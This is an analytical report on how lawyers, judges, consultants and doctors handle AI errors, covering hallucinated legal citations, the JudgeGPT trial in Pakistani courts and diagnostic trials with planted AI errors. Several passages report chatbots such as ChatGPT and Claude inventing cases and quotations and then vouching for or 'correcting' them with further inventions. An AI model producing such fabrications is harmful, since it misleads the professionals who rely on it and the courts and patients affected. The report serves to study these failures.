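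Neals said he did not know that AI was involved. But he had banned it from legal research, so he must have known about the risk. Wingate's letter does not make clear whether he knew about the clerk's use of Perplexity before the order went out. In both cases, the usual review might have caught the errors even if the judge did not know where they came from.

Consultants have made similar mistakes. In 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund part of its roughly A$440,000 fee for a report to the Australian government on a computer system that penalises welfare recipients. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, had found references to nonexistent publications and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte disclosed in the corrected version that its consultants had used GPT-4o, a general-purpose model. Somebody on the team therefore knew that AI had been used, but the disclosure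 doesn't show who added the false references or whether that person knew that models invent sources.

### Verification drift

Opponents, judges or outside readers discovered most of these incidents, and they could not see how the work was done. Armin Alimardani, a law lecturer at the University of Wollongong in Australia, studied the work of people he had trained himself, and describes the study in LSJ, the magazine of the Law Society of New South Wales. The 72 students on his course on law and emerging technologies had to write a report about autonomous vehicles. He encouraged them to use AI, gave them guidance, and had them practise writing prompts and verifying AI output in several sessions, with feedback. Each student also submitted a note on how they had used AI. Twenty-eight students (39%) let him include their assignments in the study.

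Several of the students did not follow the training. They rarely cited a nonexistent source, but more often misreported what a real one said. One student wrote that autonomous vehicles could remove nine out of ten cars in urban areas. The source made this claim only for shared "TaxiBots" combined with high-capacity public transport in a mid-sized European city. Another student gave a correct figure for the material moved by driverless trucks but assigned it to a particular year, which the source did not do.

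Alimardani suggests that the students experienced what he calls verification drift. People start out cautious, but as they read more of the confidently worded and mostly accurate text, they come to trust it and see less need to check it.

The study can't show that the students drifted into checking less, because it didn't record how often they checked at the beginning and again later. Students who barely checked from the start would have produced the same assignments. The study also had no comparison group, and students can misquote a source without any help from AI. The article does not give the number of students who made errors, and those who agreed to take part may have been more careful than the rest. It does show that some people make these mistakes shortly after practising how to avoid them, at least in coursework rather than court filings.

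Alimardani's account of his own marking may be more telling. He taught the subject, knew that the students had used AI and had warned them about plausible inaccuracies, but he still overlooked several when he first marked their work. He found them only when he spent several hours on each assignment comparing every claim with its source.

### The cost of checking

In traditional research, a lawyer usually finds and reads a case before citing it. A chatbot supplies the finished paragraph first, so reading the case becomes a separate task at the end, when the deadline is close and the document already looks complete. Charlotin's data suggest that time pressure contributes to the errors.

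Suppose it takes ten minutes to open a case and confirm that it supports the claim. A brief with 30 citations then takes five hours to check. If AI saved the lawyer four hours of research and drafting, checking every citation makes her slower than working without it. Alimardani also concludes that using AI and then checking exhaustively may sometimes take longer than traditional research. A lawyer who only checks that each case exists might finish in half an hour, but she would miss misdescriptions of real cases and many false quotations.

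Checking also becomes less rewarding as the tools improve, because each error takes longer to find. If each check takes *t* minutes and a share *r* of citations is correct, finding one error takes *t*/(1 − *r*) minutes on average. The table assumes ten minutes per check and independent errors.

| Share of citations that are right | Checking time per error found | Briefs with at least one error, at 30 citations each |
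|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 hour 40 minutes | 96% |
| 98% | 8 hours 20 minutes | 45% |
| 99.5% | 33 hours 20 minutes | 14% |

A lawyer who checked three full briefs prepared with the best of these tools would have a 64% chance of finding no errors, even though one brief in seven would contain one. She might reasonably conclude that checking is a waste of time, and her own checks would then have made her less cautious. If verification drift exists, this could be one of its causes, alongside the persuasive tone that Alimardani emphasises.

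Some work is harder to check than a court citation. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Legal Fact Verification with GenAI*, interviewed 18 lawyers who work outside court on matters such as company acquisitions and regulatory compliance. These lawyers have to compare what clients tell them with official registers and other documents, and resolve any conflicts. For example, one contract's description of a company's ownership might contradict the list of shareholders in another. No single database contains the right answer, and new documents can reopen a question the lawyer thought was settled.

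The lawyers said they used generative AI for tasks they considered low-risk, such as drafting and improving the language. They limited their use of it for verifying facts because they were concerned about accuracy, confidentiality and liability. But lawyers who are aware of the risks can still let errors in through drafting, which is how the invented quotations entered the Louisiana case. Someone who uses a chatbot only to improve a text may not expect it to add a new claim, so Alimardani advises checking even edited text and summaries.

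The interviews are limited evidence of what lawyers do. Han and colleagues found their participants through personal contacts, and ten of the 18 had no more than 18 months' experience. Eleven described themselves as frequent or very frequent users of generative AI. The researchers interviewed each lawyer about their practice for 45 to 60 minutes but did not watch them work, so the interviews can't show whether the lawyers still check when they are busy.

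### Why other checks fail

Most lawyers at least glance over a document before they file it, but a glance is unlikely to reveal an invented citation. Legal citations follow a fixed format that a language model can easily reproduce, and no lawyer knows every past case. In AI-generated text, false citations also often appear among real ones, in equally competent prose.

Documents also pass between people who may each assume that someone else has checked the citations. Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* describes an extradition appeal in which a CPS document cited two authorities that did not exist. Junior counsel copied them into another document, and nobody noticed when the court considered permission to appeal. In Mississippi, a judge fined four lawyers a total of $8,000 after both sides in a case cited authorities that did not exist. She warned local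 counsel, who appear in their home court on behalf of lawyers from elsewhere, against acting as a rubber stamp.

Adding reviewers can make an invented case more likely to get through. Suppose that one person who feels fully responsible catches it 90% of the time, while three people who rely on each other might each catch it only 20% of the time. If their chances of missing it are independent, all three will miss it 51% of the time (0.8³), compared with 10% for the single reviewer. But an extra reader can also help. In the extradition appeal, junior counsel eventually questioned the two authorities, shortly before the other side did.

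Asking the same chatbot to check its work isn't independent verification either. The lawyers in *Mata* submitted ChatGPT's own text as evidence that its cases existed. The Louisiana lawyer asked Claude to repair quotations the chatbot had invented. In both incidents, the extra step probably did harm because it gave the lawyers a reason to think they had dealt with the problem.

Software can help if it looks up each citation in a real database, because the database is then the independent source. Charlotin has built a tool to find invented references, but says he can't guarantee it won't make mistakes. Even with a perfect lookup, the lawyer would still have to read each case.

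### Carelessness or lack of understanding?

Lawyers had a duty to read cases before citing them long before AI, and a lawyer who does so will discover an invented case without knowing anything about language models. Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana judge who serves on the American Bar Association's task force on AI, told lawyers to do their job and read the cases. The CPS took a similar view of the error in its extradition appeal, telling the court that AI may have been the immediate source but that the "operative cause" was the failure to verify, according to the Law Gazette.

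But Schlegel also said that too many lawyers still don't understand the technology's limits. They could include lawyers who know that chatbots invent cases but don't know which checks are adequate. The table shows what might have prevented each incident.

| Incident | Check that was missing | AI knowledge that might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| New York lawyers, 2023 | Finding the cited cases in a legal database | A chatbot can invent a case and then invent its text |
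| Louisiana lawyer, 2026 | Comparing the second draft with the judgments | A chatbot's corrections can also be inventions |
| English prosecutor, 2026 | Looking up *R v J* | Probably that a search engine's summary may come from AI |
| Judge Neals, 2025 | Completing the review before release | Probably none, since his chambers already prohibited AI for research |
| Judge Wingate, 2025 | Completing the review before release | Unclear |
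| Deloitte, 2025 | Opening the publications in the reference list | Unclear |

Diligence would probably have been enough in every row of the table, while knowledge of AI would have helped in only some. The Louisiana case shows why it is hard to separate carelessness from ignorance of AI. The lawyer was careless to file a draft he had not reviewed, but he might have taken more care if he had understood that Claude could not correct its own quotations without the text of the judgments. The lawyer for State Farm made a similar mistake when she wrongly believed that her AI tool was connected to Westlaw. Both lawyers needed to know how a particular tool worked, and a general warning that AI makes things up did not tell them.

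A lawyer's good record doesn't settle the question either. Legal Futures reports that after the extradition appeal, managers reviewed 78 other cases by the same CPS lawyer and found no similar problems. This fits an isolated lapse. But if the lawyer had rarely used AI in those cases, the review would be weak evidence of how carefully he or she checks its output. Even if the lawyer had used AI in all 78, finding no problems would be compatible with an error rate of nearly 4%.

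We know these professionals' reasons mostly from their own explanations to courts or officials, and they had a stake in how those explanations were received. In 2023 a lawyer could hope for some sympathy by saying he did not know ChatGPT invented cases. By 2026 the judge in the Louisiana case wrote that ignorance of the risks is "no longer an excuse", so a lawyer gained less by claiming ignorance and more by admitting the mistake and promising better checks. Some of the apparent shift from ignorance to carelessness may therefore be a change in what lawyers are willing to tell a judge.

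## What did training change in how judges use AI?

After the Louisiana lawyer filed quotations that Claude had invented, the judge ordered him to take a three-hour course. Researchers have tested whether training changes how judges use AI in a large randomised trial in Pakistan's trial courts. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports that judges who learned to use a particular AI tool used it far more than judges who had the same tool but took a general course. They also used it more for tasks where mistakes are less likely. The trial didn't measure whether they became better at catching the tool's mistakes.

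### The tool and the courses

The tool, JudgeGPT, is a chatbot that the researchers built on OpenAI's GPT-4 models, which were several generations old by 2026. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, searching 129,235 Pakistani judgments and statutes by keyword, and its footnotes link to the passages it retrieved. The model has a hidden instruction to cite only the cases supplied to it.

Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 inhabitants, compared with 22 in the European Union, and its trial courts had about 1.9 million pending cases in 2024. Before the experiment, only about a quarter of the judges said they were familiar with language models. The 1,559 participants were volunteers and made up about half of the country's trial judges. The researchers randomly assigned them to three conditions.

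| Condition | Judges | Access to JudgeGPT | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | Using JudgeGPT in judicial work |
| General training with access | 180 | Yes | Technology and law |
| Control group | 182 | No | Technology and law |

The targeted course had six 90-minute evening lectures on Zoom over three weeks, five home assignments that required using AI, and a final project. Judges practised legal research, summarising and drafting with JudgeGPT, and repeatedly checked its output against the sources. The lectures covered bias and invented citations. They recommended improving and summarising text as useful, low-risk uses of AI, and warned that a language model is especially likely to hallucinate when it answers an open legal question.

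The general course also had six lectures, on subjects such as legal search tools, machine learning and the biases of AI. It included some information about risks but did not teach judges how to use JudgeGPT. The trial's design document, *Courts of Tomorrow* (2024), also describes a planned warning about hallucinations, to be shown inside the tool to judges who had access but only general training. The trial therefore compares detailed practice with a general introduction, and both groups of users had some warning.

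### How much the judges used the tool

Judges with targeted training logged in about 56 more times than the control group and sent about 212 more prompts. Judges with access and general training logged in about 10 more times than the control group and sent about 25 more prompts.

Much of that gap is due to timing. According to the design document, the researchers randomly assigned volunteers in two rounds. In February 2024 they split 979 early volunteers into 487 who took the targeted course that spring and 492 who took it in September. In October they divided 580 later volunteers among all three conditions, with 218 in the targeted course. Early volunteers could therefore accumulate logins for months before anyone with general training had an account. The platform's monthly totals match the reported averages if the researchers stopped counting around April 2025. By then the judges with general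 training had had access to the tool for about three months, and the first targeted group for about fourteen.

Counting from the week each judge received access gives a fairer comparison. After 40 weeks, judges with targeted training had averaged nearly 60 logins and more than 200 prompts. Those with general training had averaged about 20 logins and fewer than 50 prompts, so the targeted group had sent about four times as many prompts.

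Even this comparison isn't fully random, because most of the judges with targeted training were early volunteers. Early volunteers reported heavier workloads than later ones (about 6.5 out of 10, compared with 6.1), more confidence in their legal research and more use of online legal resources. Only the 580 later volunteers allow a random comparison of the two courses, and Mehmood and colleagues report their survey answers but not their logins. Compared with the control group, the share who called themselves frequent users of generative AI was an estimated 8 percentage points higher among judges given targeted training and 7 points higher among those given general training, but neither difference was clearly distinguishable from zero. The estimate was 21 points in the first group of early volunteers.

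Targeted training probably increased use, since modest differences between early and later volunteers are unlikely to explain a fourfold gap in prompts. Some of the extra use was homework. Active users sent an average of 76 prompts in March 2024, when the first course was running, compared with 26 in August. But homework can't explain why the gap between judges given the two kinds of training kept widening after the courses ended.

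Of JudgeGPT's 1,531 registered users, 692 logged in at least once in March 2025, but only 234 did in May 2026. The judges may have lost interest in AI or moved to newer chatbots, and JudgeGPT's records don't show which. Control judges could use ordinary chatbots throughout the trial, and 55% of them called themselves frequent users of generative AI. The trial therefore compares JudgeGPT with whatever AI the judges would have used anyway.

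The survey also asked judges whether they supported using generative AI in their work. On a four-point scale, support in both trained groups was about 0.22 points higher than in the control group. A court administrator could not tell from these attitudes alone that one trained group was using the tool much more than the other.

### What they asked it to do

The researchers used a language model to sort the judges' conversations by task. They gave it what the judges typed but not JudgeGPT's answers. The table covers 805 judges and shows how the average judge divided her conversations among the main tasks.

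| Task | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Open legal questions | 40% |
| Improving existing text | 17% |
| Writing new text | 15% |
| Finding laws or cases | 12% |
| Help with deciding a case | 8% |
| Summarising or answering questions about a document | 4% |

Targeted training led judges to use AI more for improving text and writing summaries, and less for open legal questions, than general training did. The judges had apparently followed the course's advice. A judge who asks whether a plaintiff must appear in person when filing a family suit has to do some research to check the answer, but she can compare a corrected paragraph with her own draft in a minute.

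The shift was limited, since open legal questions remained the most common task. In about 18% of conversations, judges asked the AI to do a central part of their job, such as deciding the outcome or writing the opinion, and gave it little guidance beyond the facts. One judge described a dispute between two brothers over their late father's business and asked how the case should be decided. The conversations don't show whether the judge followed the answer.

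Judges can get better results by using AI for safer tasks, even if they are no better at spotting its mistakes. Suppose JudgeGPT is right in 95% of text corrections and 80% of answers to open questions, and that a judge accepts 98% of right outputs and catches 20% of wrong ones in both tasks. The accuracy formula then gives her an accuracy of 94.1% on corrections and 82.4% on open questions. If a course persuades her to move a tenth of her use from open questions to corrections, her overall accuracy rises by 1.2 percentage points, but she still accepts 80% of the wrong answers to the open questions she asks.

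A judge who uses AI for safer tasks may still accept more mistakes overall if she also uses it more often. At the same rates, a judge who sends 50 prompts, half of them open questions, accepts five wrong outputs. If she sends 200 prompts, 40% of them open questions, she accepts between 17 and 18. Some of these would replace mistakes she would have made without AI, so the total alone doesn't show that her work has become worse.

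The course may have improved checking as well, since the judges practised it repeatedly. But the platform's records of logins, internet addresses and conversations don't show whether a judge opened a footnote or looked up a case. The researchers also didn't plant errors in JudgeGPT's answers, so they couldn't count how many the judges caught. The trial therefore provides no estimate of *a* or *o*, and we can't tell whether targeted training improved discrimination.

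### Cases resolved and appeals

To see whether JudgeGPT affected the courts' output, Mehmood and colleagues used official records from 118 districts for 2021 to 2024. These records count cases by district, so they calculated the share of each district's judges who were in the first targeted group. They tested whether districts with a higher share had a larger rise in resolved cases in 2024.

They estimate that a district would resolve 9,239 more cases a year if all its judges had been in that group. About 20% of judges in the median district were in it, which implies 1,848 more cases, or 6.3% of the average district's total. *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) describes this as a 6.3% jump in the median district, but a few very large districts raise the average used to calculate that figure. A district with the median caseload resolves about 11,700 cases a year, so 1,848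 more would be a rise of 16% there.

We can't tell from this result what training contributed, because the judges in the first targeted group received JudgeGPT and the course together, and the judges with general training did not get the tool until 2025, after the records end. Access to JudgeGPT alone might have produced anywhere from none to all of the gain.

There are also reasons to doubt the size of the gain, and perhaps whether JudgeGPT caused it. With an average of 20 judges per district, the estimate implies that each judge in the group resolved about 462 more cases a year, a rise of about a third. But judges with targeted training sent only a little over 200 prompts each in their first 40 weeks, which works out to about two extra resolved cases per prompt. A judge could reuse one AI-drafted order in many similar cases, but the paper doesn't show that judges did this.

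The random draw decided which volunteers took the course first, but not how many judges volunteered in each district. Suppose two districts have 20 judges each, and ten volunteer in one and two in the other. If half of the volunteers in each enter the first group, that group makes up a 25% share of the judges in one district and a 5% share in the other, and the difference comes entirely from the judges' enthusiasm. Districts with many keen judges might have sped up in 2024 anyway. Mehmood and colleagues found no significant differences between high-share and low-share districts before the trial, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it. The remaining early volunteers in the same districts also received JudgeGPT in September 2024, so some of the gain credited to the first group could be theirs.

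The paper's summary table gives the share of judges in the first group a mean of 1.68 and a maximum of 48, although a share can't exceed 1. The mistake may be only in the table. But if the analysis used some counts of judges instead of shares, large districts would have had the highest values. The total number of cases resolved in Pakistan rose by 50% in 2024, and large districts would normally account for most of that increase whether or not their judges used JudgeGPT. An alternative analysis used the number of trained judges and accounted for the size of the district's bench. The estimated effect was still positive, but with all controls included it fell just short of the usual 5% significance level.

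A court can also resolve more cases by deciding them carelessly, so the researchers checked the appeal rate, which averaged 19.4 per 1,000 resolved cases. The estimated fall at median exposure was less than 0.2 per 1,000, and the evidence for any fall was weak. Judges with JudgeGPT did not report longer hours or a heavier workload.

The appeal rate is reassuring about large failures, but it could miss the kind of mistake that language models make, such as inventing a precedent. A litigant who loses because of an invented precedent may not notice, or may not be able to afford an appeal. The records also don't show how appeals ended. If JudgeGPT had caused more decisions that deserved reversal but no more appeals, these figures would look the same. Mehmood and colleagues expect it may take several years before they can study reversals in the higher courts.

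### The quality of written opinions

The researchers also collected about 4,000 opinions that judges had written before and after the intervention. *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* reports that legal experts could not feasibly evaluate so many, so the researchers used a language model, GPT-5-mini. It compared each judge's earlier and later opinions for clarity, presentation of the facts, legal reasoning and overall quality. It rated the later opinion better in about 59% of comparisons for judges who used JudgeGPT with targeted training, compared with 42% for the control group.

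This is weak evidence of an improvement. The comparison covers 259 judges, and the difference of 17 percentage points is significant only at the 10% level. The judges' assigned condition only weakly predicted their actual use of JudgeGPT, which can make the usual significance tests unreliable. A test designed for this problem did not rule out that JudgeGPT had no effect under either kind of training (*p* = 0.19).

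It is also unclear why the control group scored 42%. The grader could declare a tie, and if ties count as not preferring the later opinion, 42% might mean that nothing had changed. If the grader had been required to choose a winner every time, the figure would suggest that control judges' opinions had become worse, and their decline would account for about half of the 17-point difference.

To check the grader, the researchers asked two Pakistani lawyers to compare 90 pairs of opinions without knowing who had written them or which came first. Excluding ties, the lawyers agreed with each other on the better opinion in 73.0% of pairs, and the grader agreed with them nearly as often, in 70.6%. When both lawyers preferred the same opinion, the grader agreed with them 75.9% of the time. Picking at random would give about 50%, so the grader's choices partly reflected what lawyers mean by quality.

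But the lawyers and the grader judged how well the opinions read as legal texts, so they could have missed the same errors. An invented case in the right place can make an opinion read better. Judges who used JudgeGPT also submitted opinions with more text that a detection program classified as AI-generated. The share was 15% in the control group and about 8 percentage points higher among judges with targeted training. A language model may favour prose that a similar model has polished. To learn whether accuracy had improved, the researchers would have needed to look up the cited authorities and compare the facts in the opinions with the case files.

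The opinions don't show that targeted training works better than general training either. Judges who had JudgeGPT but only general training had a larger estimated improvement in quality (40 points) than those with targeted training, but the estimate is so uncertain that the true effect could easily be zero. According to an appendix to the paper, access to AI without targeted training may reduce the quality of opinions, but the reported estimates provide no evidence of this.

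### A trial with government officials

*AI Education as State Capacity* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2024) reports an earlier trial in Pakistan that randomly assigned senior government officials, rather than judges, to workshops on AI. The workshops changed the officials' attitudes to adopting AI and also their policy decisions, including how much money they allocated to digitisation. Citizens also gave trained officials better ratings for their efforts on an online platform, particularly in land disputes.

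In a second randomisation, the researchers assigned some participants to what they call AI fairness activism. This made officials less willing to adopt AI, reduced the funding, and lowered citizens' ratings. A course about AI can therefore make people more or less inclined to adopt it, depending on what it teaches. In the JudgeGPT trial, by contrast, judges supported AI to a similar degree after either kind of training, perhaps because they had all volunteered for a programme on technology.

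Neither trial shows which attitude leads to better decisions. An official who puts less money into digitisation after learning about unfair algorithms may have avoided a harmful system or turned down a useful one. Citizens' ratings are closer to a practical result, but people can be pleased with an official's efforts in a land dispute even if the decision was wrong. The officials' trial also didn't measure how they responded to individual pieces of AI advice, some right and some wrong, as a doctor has to when software suggests a diagnosis.

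## Can trained doctors catch an AI system's errors?

Trained doctors catch some of an AI system's errors, but they follow enough wrong advice to make their diagnoses noticeably worse. The most direct evidence comes from three randomised trials in Pakistan led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at the Lahore University of Management Sciences. Every participant had taken a course on using large language models. The first trial compared doctors who could consult ChatGPT with those who could not. In the other two, the researchers planted errors in ChatGPT's advice.

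### Diagnosis with and without ChatGPT

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports the first trial, which ran from December 2024 to May 2025. Sixty licensed physicians entered and 58 completed it. According to LUMS, all of them had 20 hours of training, which included how to recognise AI errors. One group could consult GPT-4o as well as their usual resources. The other could use the medical database PubMed, Google without its AI summaries, or anything else except a language model, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among medical doctors*.

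The doctors had 75 minutes to work through up to six vignettes (short written descriptions of patients). For each one, they listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against them, chose the most likely diagnosis, and proposed up to three next steps. Graders then awarded points without knowing which group each doctor was in. The table shows the scoring rules from the first trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), and from the third trial's registry entry, as reproduced in Syfrah (2026). The second trial's registration has the same rules as the first.

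| Part of the answer | Maximum points, first and second trials | Maximum points, third trial |
|---|---|---|
| Each of three possible diagnoses | 1 | 1 |
| Findings that support it | 2 | 1 |
| Findings that oppose it | 2 | 1 |
| Most likely diagnosis | 2 | 18 |
| Each of three next steps | 2 | 1 |

If the graders scored the findings once for each possible diagnosis, the most likely diagnosis was worth 2 of 23 points in the first two trials and 18 of 30 in the third. A doctor in the first trial could therefore choose the wrong disease and still get a high score for careful reasoning.

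Doctors with GPT-4o scored 71.4% on average and those without it scored 42.6%, a difference of 27.5 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Both groups spent about ten minutes on each case. But GPT-4o alone scored about 83%, 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it. Some doctors may have asked it poor questions, and others may have rejected good answers.

LUMS reports that the doctors still outperformed GPT-4o in 31% of cases, and Qazi says that these involved warning signs and contextual factors that GPT-4o seems to have missed. If, for example, the doctors beat GPT-4o by ten points on average in those cases, they must have trailed it by about 21 points in the others to end up 11.5 points behind overall. In that example, a doctor who could tell the two kinds of case apart, and accepted GPT-4o's answer only where it was better, would have scored about 86%, more than either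 the average doctor or GPT-4o.

A better score on written cases may not mean better care. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, health workers at clinics in Nigeria drafted care plans for real patients and could revise them after feedback from a language model. Academic physicians who later read a sample of the notes preferred the plans made with AI, but physicians who had examined the same patients on site saw little or no improvement in diagnoses and treatment decisions.

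### Did the training make the difference?

None of the three trials measures the effect of training, because all three recruited only trained doctors. In the first, the doctors without GPT-4o had taken the same course as those with it, so the trial measures what access to GPT-4o does for trained doctors. Untrained doctors might have gained less from it, or just as much. The trial therefore can't show what LUMS concludes from it, that access to AI is not enough and that training is essential.

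AcademicJobs' *Cheap AI Chatbots Transform Medical Diagnoses in Low-Resource Areas*, a news summary, reports that the gains were largest among doctors with less than 8.5 years' experience and those who rarely used language models. It presents this as evidence that training is valuable. But the frequent users had taken the course too, and the inexperienced doctors may have had more to gain from good advice.

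The best-known evidence for training comes from comparing this trial with an older US one. The older trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), tested 50 physicians who had not taken such a course. UVA Health's *Does AI Improve Doctors’ Diagnoses?* reports a median score of 76.3% for physicians with ChatGPT Plus and 73.7% for those with conventional resources. ChatGPT alone scored more than 92%. Sánchez gives a 95% confidence interval of −4 to 8 points for the benefit of access to ChatGPT, so the trial is compatible with a small loss or a modest gain. Andrew Parsons, one of the researchers, said the results probably mean that doctors need formal training in using AI.

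The American physicians had less room to improve because they scored much higher without AI, but this doesn't explain the whole difference. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the model alone scored 16 points higher than physicians without it, while physicians with access scored only two points higher after adjustment. That is about an eighth of the improvement they could have had by copying the model's answers. In Pakistan, the doctors gained 27.5 of a possible 39 points, or about 70%.

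We would expect this result if training helped, but several other differences between the trials could have produced it. The Pakistani doctors scored much lower without AI, so they had more reason to accept the model's answers, whatever the course had taught them. They also used a newer model, worked on different vignettes and had 75 minutes instead of the Americans' 60. Sánchez notes that nobody has tested the explanations offered for the small gain in the American trial.

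The benefit of access also varies between other trials. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 physicians made decisions about testing and treatment, with or without GPT-4. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes the improvement as modest, and suggests that benefits may be stronger when doctors receive AI-literacy training. *Impact of LLM Assistance on Physician Decision-Making* found a significant improvement with GPT-4o among 249 physicians in Indonesia, Kenya and the Netherlands. Because the trials differ in tasks, models and doctors, comparing them can't isolate the effect of AI-literacy training.

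### Wrong advice in half the cases

The second trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran from June to August 2025. Its 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients, and could choose to open a recommendation from GPT-4o for each one.

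In ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, half of the doctors could see GPT-4o's six recommendations unaltered. The other half could see versions in which the researchers had put errors into three of the six. The researchers describe these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and say that trained doctors should be able to identify them. The vignettes came in random order, so the doctors could not predict which recommendations were wrong.

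Doctors given error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9%, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. The course had taught these doctors to evaluate AI output, but wrong advice still lowered their scores. They might have done worse without the course, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

The average understates the errors' effect, because half of the recommendations in the flawed group were right. The preprint reports a separate score for the most likely diagnosis, which was 90.5% in the error-free group and 76.1% in the flawed group. If the errors did not affect the doctors' work on the three patients with correct advice, the flawed group would have scored 90.5% on those patients and about 61.7% on the three with wrong advice, a gap of nearly 29 points.

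The effect may have been larger for doctors who read the wrong advice. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the errors had no effect on the other 30%, the gap among those who consulted it would be about 41 points. This estimate is rough because the doctors who chose to consult ChatGPT may already have been less sure of their own diagnoses.

The calculation also assumes that the errors did not make doctors distrust the correct advice. A doctor who noticed one planted error might have started to reject correct advice too. Her score would then have fallen partly because of under-reliance, and the 61.7% estimate would be too low. Only separate scores for the flawed and unflawed cases would distinguish the two effects.

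### Was the flawed advice worse than none?

The second trial shows that doctors did better with error-free advice than with advice that was wrong half the time. It had no group of doctors without AI, so it does not show that doctors would have done better without it. The trial's registry entry labels the error-free group "No Intervention", but these doctors had recommendations from GPT-4o for all six patients.

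How good those doctors would have been makes a large difference. If *u* is the doctors' accuracy without AI, the accuracy formula implies that AI improves their decisions on average when

*p* > (*u* − *o*) / (*a* − *o*),

where *p* is again the share of cases in which the AI is right. Take the estimates above for the most likely diagnosis, with *a* at 90.5% and *o* at 61.7%, and treat these scores as shares of correct diagnoses. If the doctors were right 70% of the time on their own, they would benefit from any AI that was right in more than 29% of cases, and even the flawed advice in this trial would have helped them. If they were right 80% of the time, the AI would have to be right in more than 64% of cases, and the flawed advice would have done harm.

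Doctors without a language model scored only 42.6% in the first trial, but that may not be a fair baseline for the second. Using it would make even the flawed advice look very helpful. The first trial's doctors scored 71.4% when they used GPT-4o freely, slightly less than the 73.3% scored by doctors in the second trial who received wrong recommendations half the time. This would be odd if the two trials were equally difficult. The second trial's vignettes may have been easier, or the doctors may have found a prepared recommendation more useful than a chatbot they had to question themselves.

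### When following wrong advice is reasonable

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from a colleague also misleads doctors. A drop in accuracy after bad advice therefore doesn't by itself show a weakness specific to their use of AI. To test for such a weakness, the researchers would have had to present the same errors to some doctors as a colleague's advice. The chest X-ray experiment described earlier made this comparison, and whether the advice was attributed to AI or a colleague made little difference.

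They also argue that how much a doctor should defer to an AI depends on how accurate each of them is and whether they make different mistakes. Suppose the doctor is right in 70% of cases and the AI in 85%. If she is wrong in every case where the AI is wrong, she can never correct it and should accept all its advice. If their errors are independent, she is right and the AI is wrong in 10.5% of cases (0.70 × 0.15). If she overruled the AI in exactly those cases, she would reach 95.5% accuracy.

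But she would have to tell them apart from the 25.5% of cases in which the AI is right and she is wrong (0.30 × 0.85). When only one of them is right, there is about a 71% chance that it is the AI, unless something in the case favours her own diagnosis. A planted-error trial will therefore count some sensible decisions to follow the AI as mistakes. In the first trial, the doctors did better than GPT-4o in 31% of cases, which suggests that the two make different mistakes and that doctors would probably gain something from looking for cases where they are right and the AI is wrong.

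The objection is a good reason not to call every doctor who followed a planted error careless. With only six cases, the participants had little chance to discover that half of the advice was wrong, and they presumably expected ChatGPT to perform as usual. But the researchers intended trained doctors to be able to identify the errors from the case itself. If they succeeded, a doctor didn't have to rely on ChatGPT's general record, because the vignette contained evidence against the advice. A group without AI would have helped show whether doctors could make the right diagnosis from that evidence.

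### Accuracy cues from other models

In the second trial, the doctors had no indication of which recommendations to check more closely. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested whether other AI models could provide one. The trial recruited 72 doctors, who were required to have at least ten hours of training in using a language model, including practice in writing prompts and evaluating answers. Each doctor assessed six vignettes and could open recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. This time, the recommendations for three of the six vignettes contained deliberate errors in both groups.

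One group also saw two cues whenever they opened a recommendation. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test questions, to give the doctors a realistic idea of its general performance. The second was a rating for that particular recommendation, averaged across three language models from different families and shown as a number and a coloured light. The light was green if the rating was 100%, orange if it was lower but at least equal to ChatGPT's general accuracy, and red if it was below that accuracy.

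Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be substantial or quite small. The study recruited more than the 50 participants planned in its registry entry, which was last updated in March 2026. The larger sample makes the estimate more precise, provided that nobody extended recruitment because of interim results.

The 7.6-point gain can't be compared with the 14-point loss in the second trial, because the scoring had changed. The most likely diagnosis was now worth about 60% of the marks. If the entire gain came from doctors who switched from a diagnosis worth nothing to the most accurate one, it would mean about one more correct diagnosis in every eight cases. Under the second trial's scoring, the same change would have raised the average by only about one point.

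Unlike a blanket warning, the traffic light changes from case to case, so it could make doctors more suspicious of wrong recommendations without making them reject right ones. But the doctors saw both cues together, so we can't tell from the trial how much the light contributed. Part of the gain could have come from the accuracy figure, if it made them more careful with every recommendation. Half of the advice was wrong, so even general suspicion could have raised their scores.

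The planted errors may also have been unusually easy for the other models to detect, because the researchers had inserted them and the other models were not especially likely to make the same mistakes. ChatGPT's own errors may be harder to catch. Models trained on similar text can make the same mistake about a rare disease or miss the same symptom, so all three might agree on a wrong diagnosis.

In ordinary practice, less of the advice is wrong than in the trial, so a larger share of the red lights would be false alarms, as with tests for a rare disease. Suppose the other models give a red light to 90% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. Then 90% of the red lights are justified when half of the advice is wrong, as in the trial, but only 50% are when a tenth of it is wrong. That 50% falls to about 36% if the models detect only half of ChatGPT's natural errors instead of 90%.

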